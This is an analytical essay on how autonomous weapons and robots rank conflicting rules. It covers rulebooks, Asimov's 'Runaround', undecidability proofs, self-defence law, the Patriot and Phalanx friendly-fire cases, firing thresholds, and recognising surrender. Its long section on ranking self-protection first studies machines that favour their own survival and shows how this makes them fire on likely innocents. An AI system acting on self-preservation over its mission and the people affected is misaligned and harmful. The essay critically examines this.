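All these methods need someone to rank or weigh every pair of objectives. A rulebook, which is a partially ordered set of rules, lets its writers leave some pairs unranked. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the idea at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, and described it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). In February 2026, Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, Konstantin Slutsky and Emilio Frazzoli, who all worked on that paper, published a fuller method for controlling robots.

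In a rulebook, each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance. Censi and colleagues choose these measures carefully because they expect that a car will sometimes have to break rules. If a speed rule recorded only whether the car exceeded 45 km/h, a car that had already done so would have no reason to slow down, so they count the time spent above the limit. For collisions with people, they propose measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, which makes the car brake even when it cannot avoid the impact.

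Two rules can stand in three relations, and Wongpiromsarn gives an example of each. Avoiding a collision ranks strictly above using the turn signal correctly. Staying on the drivable surface and respecting the direction of the lane have equal rank. The safety of property and the safety of animals are incomparable, meaning that the rulebook neither ranks one above the other nor declares them equal. The software then compares two outcomes, x and y, as follows:

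x is at least as good as y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

x may break a rule more badly than y does, as long as x does better on a more important rule. If the writers rank all the rules in a single order with no ties, this definition reduces to strict priority. If two rules have equal rank, engineers may combine them into one rule with a weighted sum.

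In the crossing example, suppose the rulebook ranks survival first, with an acceptable risk of 0.30, and places stopping the man and capturing him below it as incomparable objectives. Firing, advancing and withdrawing all keep the risk within that limit. Withdrawing ranks below the other two because it neither stops the man nor captures him. Firing is better at stopping him and advancing is better at capturing him, so the rulebook doesn't rank either action above the other.

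The robot still has to act, so a person must complete the ranking. Censi and colleagues propose that national regulations, based on public discussion, should ideally set the main priorities, and that developers should resolve whatever remains open until the order is complete. Developers may rank two unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank, or add new rules at the bottom. The team proved that none of these changes reverses a preference set by the original rulebook. In the news report *Iowa State Researchers Develop Priority-Ranking Framework To Guide Robot Rule Conflicts* (Oxford, 2026), Slutsky presents this as an advantage for industry, since everyone follows the same core rules while companies "still have the freedom to innovate and design their own behavior".

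A developer can reasonably decide whether a car should squeeze past an obstacle or cross the lane line when its rulebook leaves that open. At the crossing, the same freedom would let a developer decide whether the man is shot or has a chance to surrender. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, notes that any rulebook can be completed into a strict ranking without contradicting it, and that the best plan under the completed ranking is also a best plan under the original. Both ways of completing this rulebook are consistent with it, so that result doesn't determine which one to use. The commander should make the choice before the robot leaves, or the software should ask the operator if there is time.

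Software also cannot safely infer how officers rank objectives from their past choices. Benavoli and colleagues show that people who must choose between options they find incomparable may choose differently on different occasions, and so appear irrational to a machine learning from them. An officer who fired in one exercise and tried to take a prisoner in the next may not have ranked those objectives at all.

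Completing a ranking can also serve the interests of whoever completes it. One of the nuTonomy examples ranks avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding collisions that someone else causes. A car that cannot stop then hits the obstacle in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle, which protects the oncoming driver. But the car would also stay in its lane if the obstacle were a person who had run into the road and the oncoming vehicle were empty, unless a rule about harm to people ranked higher. The company described its examples as simplified and did not present them as the rules in its cars.

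### Tiny gains and uncertain estimates

If survival ranks first in a strict list, the robot gives up a 0.90 chance of stopping the man to raise the chance of survival by 0.04, and it would do the same to raise it by 0.0001. Wongpiromsarn presents the acceptable-risk limit as a way to stop a system from over-optimising its highest rules like this.

The limit prevents the problem for most comparisons, but not for those close to it. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and mist raises the estimated risk of firing from 0.050 to 0.051. The robot now withdraws and leaves the crossing open because the estimated risk rose by 0.001. Even the smallest difference above the limit outweighs everything else, while the software ignores a fivefold difference in risk, from 0.01 to 0.05, because it stays within the limit.

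Errors in the estimates make strict lists worse. Two firing positions may be equally safe, while one has a much better view of the river. The software's estimates of survival vary slightly from second to second, so one position may score 0.951 and the other 0.949, and a moment later the scores may reverse. Because the scores almost never tie exactly, the software never compares the views. The robot may even drive back and forth between the positions, which is more dangerous than staying in either. If the top rule is "accept no risk of destruction", it always applies, because no sensor can rule out a mortar in the trees, and the software never considers the objectives below it.

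Planners who set a limit must also decide which measure of risk it applies to. Suppose that in 100 simulated runs of one action, the robot is undamaged in 95 and takes an average of 80 points of damage in the other five. The expected damage is 4. The value at risk at the 95% level, which is the damage that 95% of runs do not exceed, is 0. The conditional value at risk, which averages the worst 5% of runs, is 80. The action is within a limit of 10 under the first two measures but exceeds it under the third. Wongpiromsarn allows a different measure for each rule. This is sensible, but someone must choose each measure and know what it leaves out.

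The estimates must also account for how people react to the machine. A pedestrian is more likely to step out when a car slows near a crosswalk, so Wongpiromsarn's method calculates risk from the responses that each plan would provoke. At the crossing, the 0.70 for advancing depends on how the man reacts to a machine rolling towards him and playing a recording. Nobody has good data on that reaction, and it can't be derived from the formula.

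Wongpiromsarn's September 2026 paper turns the method into an algorithm. For each rule in turn, the software divides the range of possible plans into boxes, calculates the lowest and highest risk possible for any plan in each box, and discards boxes that cannot contain a best plan. It can stop at any time and report how far its answer might fall short of the best plan. If it stops early, it passes slightly worse plans to the next rule, so a strict ranking solved in limited time behaves like a ranking with a little slack.

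The algorithm assumes that risk changes no faster than a known rate as the plan changes. Wongpiromsarn tested it on an artificial problem with a known answer and on a simulated motorway merge, where a small change in speed usually makes a small change in risk. But a robot behind a river bank can go from safe to exposed by moving half a metre. To allow for that, engineers would have to assume a very high rate of change, and the bounds on each box would then be too wide for the algorithm to discard many boxes.

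### Contradictory rules and "Runaround"

Some sets of rules leave no permitted action. Suppose the robot must never let an armed man cross, never fire before it has identified him and never leave cover. If he starts wading across while his face is hidden, every action breaks a rule. Software that treats all three rules as hard constraints can only report that there is no solution. Oxford's report gives the example of a car that must either brake and perhaps hit a pedestrian or swerve into oncoming traffic. A rulebook always produces a choice, because the software compares the violations and picks the least bad. That choice depends on how the rules are ranked and how each violation is measured.

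Another approach is to write exceptions into the rules. Cognizant's *Can We Build the Law Into How Robots Act?* (2026), a company's account of its own research, describes a planner that predicts the result of each action and rules out actions it classifies as illegal. It uses defeasible deontic logic, a formal system for permissions and duties in which one rule can override another. For example, "fire on armed enemies" could be the default rule, and "do not fire on anyone who is surrendering" could override it. The company reports much better compliance in simulation, but found that the method fails when the robot misperceives its surroundings. In the example above, the robot would not apply the exception if its cameras missed a surrendering soldier's raised hands.

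The best-known story about a robot caught between rules is Isaac Asimov's "Runaround" (1942). Asimov's robots follow three laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. On Mercury, two men casually order a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to stay alive. The area near the selenium pool is dangerous to Speedy, and its makers have strengthened its drive to protect itself because it was expensive. As a result, Speedy circles the pool for hours without fetching the selenium or coming back.

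The ranked laws in Isaac Asimov's "Runaround" give a clear answer, though readers often take the story as proof that such laws contradict each other. Obedience ranks above self-protection, so a robot under strict priority would have gone to the pool. The robot Speedy gets stuck because its brain weighs the laws instead of ranking them. The casual order pulls it forward weakly, and the danger pushes it back more strongly the closer it gets. If the pull were 2 at every distance and the push were 100 divided by the distance in metres, the two would balance at 50 metres, and Speedy would circle the pool there. A firmer order with a pull of 4 would only move the circle in to 25 metres.

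One of the men breaks the deadlock by walking into danger himself. The first law then outweighs the other two, and Speedy comes to rescue him. The story shows the risk of weighted objectives that change with position, since a robot can settle at a point where it achieves none of them. It is weak evidence against strict priority, which would have had a different fault. A strictly obedient Speedy might have been destroyed at the pool, following an order the men gave without thinking about the danger.

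### A proof about logical limits

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, briefly mention "Runaround" and then look for a harder problem than contradictory goals. They want a case in which one choice is clearly right, the robot has all the information and nothing happens by chance, but a computer still cannot always find that choice.

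In one example, an apparently reformed villainess has written the software for a railway switch and hands over the complete code. A robot guard must keep her in custody if any input would make the program send a train onto a track where people are working. If no such input exists, the guard must eventually release her.

The proof rests on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop running. Suppose a program A could always do this correctly. A second program could then take any program's text and use A to determine whether that program stops when given its own text as input. The second program loops forever if A outputs yes and stops if A outputs no. When run on its own text, it would stop if and only if it doesn't stop, which is a contradiction, so A cannot exist.

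The villainess can hide the same problem in her switch. Her program takes an input of n digits, runs another program for n steps, and sends the train towards the workers only if that program has stopped by then. Some input will therefore endanger the workers if and only if the other program eventually stops. A guard that could judge every such switch could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A rule against slow or endless programs wouldn't help the guard, because the villainess's program always finishes quickly. In the paper's military version, drones land on suspicious convoys, inspect the convoys' driving software, and use deadly force only if it is malicious.

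The mathematics is sound, and it shows that no one can promise a robot that will act rightly in every conceivable case. But the result depends on assumptions that may not hold in a real mission. One is that the program must accept inputs of any length. If the switch accepts at most 20 binary digits, there are about two million possible inputs, and the guard can try them all. With 100 digits there are more than 10³⁰, so checking them all is possible in principle but would take far too long. The result also assumes that the guard must be right about every program anyone could write. Englert and colleagues concede that theirs is a worst-case result and that the difficult cases may be rare and contrived.

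The guard also has no third option, such as refusing to install software that nobody has shown to be safe. The paper recommends a similar rule for real weapons, under which manufacturers would have to supply a computer-checkable proof that the software meets its specification. Checking an existing proof is much easier than judging an arbitrary program.

The theorem also does not show that people would do better. Englert and colleagues expressly make no claim about a human guard, so their call for a ban on autonomous weapons needs other arguments. They offer some, including the danger that nobody will be held responsible for what such a weapon does. The proof also has little to do with priority lists. The guard in the proof has a single aim, so it faces no conflict between objectives. Its problem is that it cannot establish a fact about someone else's code.

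Once the robot at the crossing has its scores, it needs only a few comparisons to choose among three actions, and the process always finishes. The authors worried that a government might excuse a robot's war crime as a provably unavoidable exception. To excuse a shooting at the river this way, the government would have to show that the robot had faced an undecidable question there, not just that it had relied on a bad estimate or a badly chosen weight.

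## What happens when self-protection comes first

Designers have good reasons to rank a machine's protection high. A robot destroyed in the evening cannot guard a crossing until dawn, take a prisoner or obey a new order, so survival seems to be a condition for every other priority. Losing a machine can also mean losing the crew inside it or the soldiers behind it. Some threats also arrive too fast for a person to study the evidence and choose a response. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last two kilometres in under seven seconds.

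The argument that a robot must survive to finish its mission is weaker than it seems. If survival matters because the robot still has work to do, it makes no sense to abandon the work to survive. Yet a robot that ranks survival first will do so, as the one at the crossing did when it withdrew. The need to protect crews and respond to fast missiles is a stronger argument, but it supports protecting people and acting quickly, and a machine can do both without placing any value on itself.

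### The American rule of self-defence

American forces work under standing rules of engagement, partly secret, that the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in June 2005. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter for military lawyers in the Operational Law Handbook, summarises the parts that aren't secret and treats the 2005 text as current.

Under these rules, a unit commander always has the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property it has designated. It also includes force that directly impedes the mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, and "imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". Whoever judges whether force is imminent must consider all the facts known at the time.

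Under these rules, self-defence ranks above the mission. Even a commander with very little authority to use force for the mission, perhaps for political reasons, keeps the full right to defend the unit. The rules treat an individual soldier's self-defence as part of the unit's, so the commander may limit it, for example by ordering a sentry not to return fire if the noise would give away the platoon. Troops who respond should try to calm the situation if they have time, though the rules don't require it. They may use more force than the attacker did, but no more than a decisive response needs.

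Automating the response to a hostile act is fairly easy, because the act is a physical event, such as a bullet going through a camera. Responding to hostile intent is much harder, because the robot would be firing on an estimate of what a person is about to do. A robot that only returns fire therefore covers only part of the self-defence rule.

Soldiers don't always need self-defence to justify an attack. Once the proper authority declares an enemy force hostile, soldiers may attack its members simply for belonging to it, unless those members are surrendering or too sick or wounded to fight. Self-defence matters most when soldiers don't know who someone is, or when the countries involved are not at war.

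### Whether an uncrewed vehicle has a right to defend itself

The standing rules give the right of self-defence to commanders and members of the armed forces, and a robot is neither. It would also be hard to find a robot's right of self-defence elsewhere in law. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* traces individual self-defence to the right to life in human rights treaties, and notes that the law of armed conflict hardly mentions it. The right to life does not cover a machine, because a machine is not alive.

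The commander's right may still cover the robot. If the man shoots out its cameras, he uses force against American equipment and impedes an American mission, which fits the definition of a hostile act. The robot would then fire as the commander's instrument, and she could switch off its self-protection just as she can limit a soldier's. This is an inference from the wording of the rules, which do not explicitly settle the point.

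If the robot is only property, the case for killing to save it is weaker. American civil law lets people damage property to save a life but generally does not let them take a life to save property. Countries argue over a larger version of the same question, which is whether one country may use force because another has destroyed its drone. *Life, Liberty, and Property* (Stamper, 2021) examined this question in the US Navy's law review.

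In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that cost about $176 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump considered strikes, called them off, and said that the absence of a pilot "made a big, big difference". In January 2020 the United States nevertheless told the UN Security Council that the shootdown was one of a series of armed attacks, which would give it the right to use force in self-defence under the UN Charter. US allies did not publicly endorse the claim, and a UN investigator called it questionable.

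The disagreement is partly about how serious an attack must be to count as an armed attack. The United States includes any unlawful use of force, while the International Court of Justice includes only the gravest uses. *Disruptive Technology and the Future of International Law* relies on the court's decisions to reject the US view, and points out that enemies can now weaken a military without risking any casualties. Stamper argues that a military drone represents its state as a warship does, so destroying one could be an armed attack in some circumstances. She adds that necessity and proportionality should still restrain the response.

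The American position also creates a problem for the United States. An American F-16 later shot down an armed Turkish drone over Syria, and the Lieber Institute's *The U.S. Turkish Drone Shootdown Over Syria and the Jus Ad Bellum* examines whether that was a use of force or even an armed attack. If losing a drone always justifies force, Turkey could have claimed a right to use force against its own ally.

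The legal status of sea drones is also unsettled. The South China Morning Post's *US-Iran sea drone dispute highlights vast scope for conflict over unmanned vessels* reported that the US Navy was revising its handbook to class uncrewed vessels as warships. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* describes a continuing debate over whether an uncrewed platform is a vessel.

Stamper cites a war game in which American military personnel had to respond to the loss of an aircraft. Every team approved strikes when a pilot died, and no team did when the enemy destroyed only a drone. This is some evidence of what officers think a machine is worth, but it doesn't settle whether a robot may shoot during an attack, because a strike days later is different from a shot that stops an attacker.

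### The firing threshold

A robot that cannot be sure whether someone is attacking can make two mistakes. It can hold fire against a real attacker or shoot an innocent person. Let p be the probability that the contact is attacking, S the loss if the robot holds fire against a real attacker, and W the loss if it fires on an innocent one. The expected losses are then:

holding fire: pS

firing: (1 − p)W

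Firing has the lower expected loss when pS > (1 − p)W, which rearranges to:

p > W/(W + S)

The next table sets W at 50 and the robot's own value at 1. The figures are invented and only their ratio matters.

| What the robot expects to lose by holding fire | S | Fire when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | 1 | 0.98 |
| Itself, if it is ten times as valuable | 10 | 0.83 |
| A crew worth 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
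| Soldiers nearby worth 100 | 100 | 0.33 |
| Itself, under strict self-protection | No finite value | 0 |

The evidence about the contact is the same in every row of the table, and only the value placed on the robot changes. An uncrewed robot should be almost certain that a contact is hostile before it fires, while a robot with a crew aboard needs only even odds. Under strict self-protection, no loss to anyone else can outweigh the robot's own destruction, so the required probability falls to zero. The robot then shoots at any contact that might conceivably be hostile, including a farmer with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being an attacker.

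The formula compares only firing and holding fire. A robot that put survival first would retreat if it had a safe way out, so the zero threshold describes a robot that is cornered or can't outrun the threat. The formula also assumes that a shot always stops the attacker, that holding fire always loses the full S, and that killing a real attacker has no downside. At the crossing, killing the attacker would mean losing a prisoner and revealing the platoon's position.

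Engineers can relax some of these assumptions. If a rifleman has only a one-in-five chance of disabling the robot, S drops from 1 to 0.2 and the threshold rises to 0.996. Waiting can be better than either option when a few more seconds would show who the man is and add little danger. But adjusting the formula can't correct a bad estimate of p, and the camera's confidence score can't be used as p because it doesn't account for how rare attackers are.

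A shot can meet a low threshold and still be illegal. At a threshold of 0.33, the formula would have the robot fire on a man who is more likely to be innocent than hostile, but the law requires an attacker who is in doubt to treat him as a civilian. Designers need to apply the legal test separately and let it block the shot.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented failures of a machine's self-protection rule involve Patriot, an American air defence system. Its radar and software classify targets, and human crews fire the missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, its mission was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, but its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

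Early on 23 March, local time, two British Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As the second one descended, a Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic challenge, received no answer and launched. Their missile killed the pilot and the navigator instantly.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, explains why the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it descended to land. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

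Identification friend or foe (IFF) should have prevented the mistake. It sends an electronic challenge to an aircraft, which replies automatically if its equipment works. The battery could send encrypted challenges, but nobody had loaded its codes for the simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's equipment had failed, most likely because it had lost power, and some failures of that kind produced no warning in the cockpit. A reply to the encrypted challenge would have prevented both the classification and the launch.

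The crew had about a minute to decide, or less according to FlightGlobal, which reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks. The Cove, an Australian Army site, gives three minutes from classification to destruction, but that includes the missile's flight. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the US Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. FlightGlobal describes them as newly trained. The inquiry considered them fully trained, though their training had focused more on recognising generic threats than on spotting false alarms.

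The inquiry's summary also describes the battery as operating autonomously, meaning apart from its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and its crew saw less of the surrounding air traffic. The crew were at the controls throughout and had the authority to fire, but they could have held back because the self-defence rules allowed the launch without requiring it. The inquiry found that the crew had complied with those rules, and that the rules were too weak to prevent a friendly aircraft from being mistaken for a missile and shot down.

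The self-defence rule had in effect enlarged the battery's mission. Its assigned targets did not include aircraft, but once the software labelled the Tornado a missile, the crew could fire without an order to attack aircraft. The American policy exemptions that cover only materiel targets have the same weakness, because a limit to missiles and drones does not protect two people in a jet that the software has mistaken for a missile.

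In April another Patriot shot down a US Navy fighter and killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). The Defense Science Board's wording is garbled, but the system appears to have classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. If so, the crew may have been protecting other people, and White's death is evidence about faulty classification more than about self-protection.

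In a third incident, an American fighter pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it. Fox News reported that the battery had mistakenly tracked the fighter, and that the fighter bombed a radar in response. Two robots with strict self-protection could easily repeat this. If each treats being aimed at as a sign of attack, one robot's defensive move raises the other's estimate of p, and both may fire even though neither had a reason to start.

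The Board also considered how rare real targets were. In 30 days, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each missile. If software recognised every real missile and mislabelled only one friendly flight in 1,000, those 4,000 flights would produce four false alarms for each real missile. Only one alarm in five (0.20) would be correct, well below the 0.50 threshold for a weapon whose crew is worth as much as the people it might kill. Reaching 0.50 would require an error rate of one in 4,000, and an uncrewed machine with the 0.98 threshold would need about one in 200,000.

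The Tornado's crew died after their aircraft was labeled an anti-radiation missile. That label may have been even less likely to be correct, since the Board's summary counts ballistic missiles but mentions no real anti-radiation missile. The missing IFF reply was also weak evidence of an enemy, because silence is informative only when friendly aircraft nearly always reply. The Board found that the encrypted mode performed very poorly, as many exercises had already shown.

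The British inquiry and its reviewing officer recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, a check of each aircraft's reply after take-off, and closer airspace coordination. The Defense Science Board wanted the encrypted mode fixed, safe corridors for returning aircraft, better sharing of radar data, and more operator control over Patriot's major actions. SpaceNews summarized the board's view as being that the Patriots had too much autonomy.

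Operator control alone would probably not have saved the Tornado. The crew already had the final decision, but they lacked the wider air picture and had learned to trust the label on the screen. The largely automatic protocol was designed for heavy missile attacks, and the Board counted eight of the nine engagements against ballistic missiles as successes and the ninth as a probable success. A slower protocol could have led to more deaths in a larger bombardment, so the better remedies improve p before anyone has to decide.

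### Close-in guns and active protection

Shipboard close-in guns have the same problem and even less time to react. The American Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that can find, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself once the crew selects its automatic mode. A low firing threshold is reasonable on an empty sea, because the gun protects hundreds of sailors, which makes S very large, and a false alarm wastes little besides ammunition.

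Automatic self-defence is riskier when other ships are close. In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that confuses radar. The Phalanx, an automatic defensive gun, on the nearby frigate USS Jarrett fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the Missouri. In a 1989 exercise, the Phalanx on USS El Paso correctly identified a target drone but fired at it when it was already falling, and the rounds went on to hit USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer.

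Active protection systems do a similar job for armoured vehicles. A radar detects an incoming rocket or missile, and the system launches something to destroy it a short distance from the hull. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away arrives in less than a second, so the crew can't approve each interception. They decide beforehand whether to switch the system on.

Here the main danger falls on infantry walking beside the vehicle, who may be hit by fragments from the interception. The fragments fly whether or not the alarm was correct, so the calculation changes. Let D be the expected harm to people nearby each time the system fires. Firing costs D in every case and prevents an expected loss of pS, which gives:

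fire when p > D/S

Suppose that three crew members are worth 50 each, making S equal to 150, and that each interception has a one-in-ten chance of killing a soldier outside, making D equal to 5. The system should then fire whenever p exceeds D/S, which is about 0.03. On an uncrewed vehicle worth 1, D/S is 5. Because p can't exceed 1, the system should never fire unless the rocket would also injure the soldiers beside the vehicle. An army that moved a self-protection system from a tank to a robot without changing its settings would endanger its own infantry to save equipment.

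### Arkin's argument that robots can hold fire

The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor", software meant to block unlawful shots. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he treats a machine's low value as a moral advantage. Soldiers who are unsure about a target may fire because waiting could kill them. A robot doesn't need self-preservation as its foremost drive, or at all, so a commander can sacrifice it, and it can wait when identification is uncertain, which Arkin says removes the need for a "shoot first, ask-questions later" approach. In the formula, he wants designers to keep S small, which puts the threshold near 1.

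He adds that robots need not share human fear or anger, or the habit of fitting new information to an existing belief, which he illustrates with the cruiser USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Patriot is a reason for caution about this claim. Its software had no emotions and no stake in its own survival, but programmers had defined missiles very broadly, and the crew deferred to its classifications.

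Arkin's evidence is also mostly about people. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating noncombatants. Such figures show that human conduct could improve, but they do not measure how well a robot would distinguish combatants from noncombatants. Arkin lists making that distinction among the daunting problems still to be solved.

The most direct reply to him is that armies will not keep S small. Some robots are expensive, as Asimov's Speedy was, and a commander might make protecting a drone like the Global Hawk a high priority for that reason. Others are scarce. If the platoon cannot replace its only robot for a month, losing it tonight leaves soldiers exposed until then, and those future losses belong in S. Secret equipment also raises S because, as Stamper notes, an enemy can do more harm by seizing an uncrewed system than by destroying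 it. When soldiers walk beside the robot or sleep behind it, its destruction may lead directly to their deaths.

Some of these replies are stronger than others. If high cost makes the robot ten times as valuable, the threshold falls only from 0.98 to 0.83, and a government could decide that no robot is expensive enough to justify shooting someone who may be innocent. Designers can protect secrets by erasing the robot's memory instead of arming it against anyone who comes near. The soldiers are a harder case because human lives are at stake, which gives the lower threshold a real moral basis. Even so, the threshold should rise again once the soldiers have left.

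Arkin's claim that robots need not put themselves first still holds in a limited form. Designers can build robots this way, though these objections describe pressures that may lead them not to. An enemy could also walk up to a robot that never defends itself and disable it. Designers could counter this with retreat, an alarm or a barrier, but each would sometimes fail.

Self-preservation is only one cause of mistaken shootings. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009, when the Rangers he led had been under fire for twenty hours. Radio intercepts and reports from his snipers and machine-gun team all placed the enemy in the same location. He authorised fire on what turned out to be the wrong target, and two Rangers were wounded. A robot with no concern for its own survival would have received the same reports and might have calculated the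 same high probability that the enemy was there.

Ramos thinks software could have helped by flagging contradictions, but that a person should still decide whether to use lethal force in close ground combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is less clutter. The Tornado was in structured airspace, flying at the published speed and height for its return to base. Uncluttered surroundings make an object easier to detect, but they don't help much when nearly everything in the sky is friendly and the software's description of an enemy is too broad.

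## Where capture ranks, for prisoners and for the robot itself

A robot that gives its own survival a low priority can wait longer before it fires. Some of the people it faces will surrender in that time, and others will use it to capture the robot. "Capture" in a robot's orders can therefore refer to taking prisoners or to being captured itself. The law protects prisoners from attack but mostly leaves the robot's fate to the army that owns it.

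### Surrender as a limit on every attack

Article 40 of the First Additional Protocol forbids denial of quarter, which means ordering that there be no survivors, threatening an enemy with this, or fighting on that basis. Article 41 protects people who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, because they have surrendered, are too badly hurt to defend themselves, or are already in the enemy's power. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it is a party to the Hague Regulations of 1907, which also ban orders to give no quarter.

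Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is not protected, as the British organisation Article 36 notes in *Targeting people* (2019). They must not attack anyone they recognise, or should recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight. It is debatable whether a robot's poor night camera counts as one of those circumstances or as the fault of whoever sent the robot.

A list of the form "survive, destroy, capture" handles surrender badly. Under strict priority, the robot would shoot a man with raised hands for the smallest gain in its own safety. If capture were weighted instead, the robot would still kill him whenever its other goals outweighed capturing him. If capture came first, the robot would chase prisoners across the river whatever the risk, which the law does not require of anyone.

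The software has to apply the ban as a filter, removing every attack on a protected person from its options before ranking the rest. Once the man in the river raises his hands, firing at him is no longer an option, and the robot may wait, withdraw or advance as its owners prefer. Article 41 also requires captors to release prisoners they cannot evacuate in unusual conditions of combat, and to take feasible precautions for their safety.

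The filter still depends on whether a person is surrendering, and no camera can rule that out completely. If any chance of surrender blocked a shot, the robot could never fire at a person. The law requires a clear expression of surrender, so engineers have to decide how clear it must be, and any threshold will produce some mistakes.

### Whether a force must capture when it could kill

The ban on denying quarter does not prohibit the robot from firing at an enemy who has not surrendered. Lawyers disagree about whether a force must still try to capture him when killing him is unnecessary.

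The International Committee of the Red Cross argued for a limit of this kind in its 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in hostilities. Under the guidance, force against a lawful target must not exceed what a legitimate military purpose actually requires in the circumstances. Its example is an unarmed civilian who sits in a restaurant and passes targeting information to an attacking air force by phone. If the other side firmly controls the area, its soldiers may be able to arrest him without extra danger to themselves or bystanders. The guidance does not require soldiers to accept additional risk to capture an armed enemy.

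W. Hays Parks, a former Marine and Pentagon lawyer who had taken part in the Red Cross's expert meetings, published the best-known military reply in 2010. He argued that the treaties contain no such rule, that the Red Cross had no mandate to create one, and that the rule applied a policing standard to war. Critics also worry that soldiers who must choose within seconds might later face a prosecutor who disagrees about what was necessary. Israel's Supreme Court had come closer to the Red Cross position in 2006. It held that soldiers should, where they can, arrest a civilian taking part in hostilities rather than kill him, but not at too great a risk to their own lives.

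An expendable robot weakens that exception. If a machine makes the arrest, the added risk may be to equipment alone, and a commander who accepts the Red Cross view loses the usual reason for shooting first. On Parks's view nothing changes, because commanders never had a duty to try capture first.

Critics could draw an answer from *Out of the Loop*, where Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) point out that the law of war was never meant to ensure a "fair fight" and that states have a substantial interest in weapons that reduce the danger to their own forces. This supports an army's freedom to send a robot in place of a soldier, but it doesn't settle what the army owes an enemy once the danger has gone.

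Two practical objections seem stronger. First, the sleeping platoon depends on the robot, so losing it in an attempted arrest could still lead to deaths. Second, even under the guidance, a commander could call the shot necessary if advancing is less likely than firing to stop the man, as in the invented scores for the crossing. The duty would matter most where capture is nearly as certain as killing and nobody relies on the robot. A commander can use the rules of engagement for the night to require a challenge before any shot, without waiting for lawyers to agree.

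### How a machine could recognise surrender

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow assumes for the sake of argument that a machine can already tell soldiers from civilians. He suggests it might do so by treating every body-sized heat source within half a metre of a firearm's radar reflection as an enemy soldier. The same machine could easily miss a surrender, because it would also have to recognise what a soldier was doing when he dropped his weapon, left cover and raised his hands.

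Signals of surrender differ between countries and kinds of military unit, so Sparrow treats recognizing surrender as a matter of reading intentions. A man who surrenders intends to stop fighting and put himself under enemy control. He also intends others to see this, and intends his signal to be so plain that missing it would be unreasonable.

An enemy who surrenders to a robot may be lying. Feigning surrender to gain an advantage is perfidy, a breach of the law of war, and soldiers may fire on people whose surrender they reasonably judge to be false. If a robot accepts every apparent surrender, enemies can raise their hands whenever it appears and pick up their rifles when it leaves. If engineers make it accept fewer surrenders, it will kill people who meant to surrender. Sparrow adds in a footnote that a man who honestly surrenders to a robot that cannot hold him may be entitled to rejoin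 the war after a reasonable time if nobody comes for him. If he were fighting again the next night, he would look the same as someone who had faked surrender.

How reliable the robot must be depends on why surrender matters. If the aim is to reduce deaths, a robot that does as well as real soldiers in the field is good enough. But real soldiers are sometimes careless, so someone who thinks each surrendering person is owed protection would at least hold the robot to the standard of a soldier making every reasonable effort, and might demand near perfection. Sparrow does not choose between these standards.

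He is more definite about proposed remedies. Requiring a person to approve every attack would solve much of the problem, but the robot could not fight when its radio was jammed or when events moved too fast. Letting it attack only enemies who are firing would also work, but they would soon learn to stop firing when it came near. Rubber bullets and other "non-lethal" weapons can still kill. Radio beacons that transmit an agreed surrender signal might suit ships and tanks, but insurgents would not have them, and a soldier whose beacon broke could not surrender.

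Sparrow prefers to confine autonomous weapons to fighting where surrender is rare or easy to see. Tank crews surrender by reversing the turret, opening the hatches and standing on or beside the vehicle. Submarines surface and fly a white flag, while aircraft in combat have no widely agreed way to surrender. Surrender is hardest to recognize among infantry in a jungle or a city, and almost as hard to recognize in a man wading a river in the dark.

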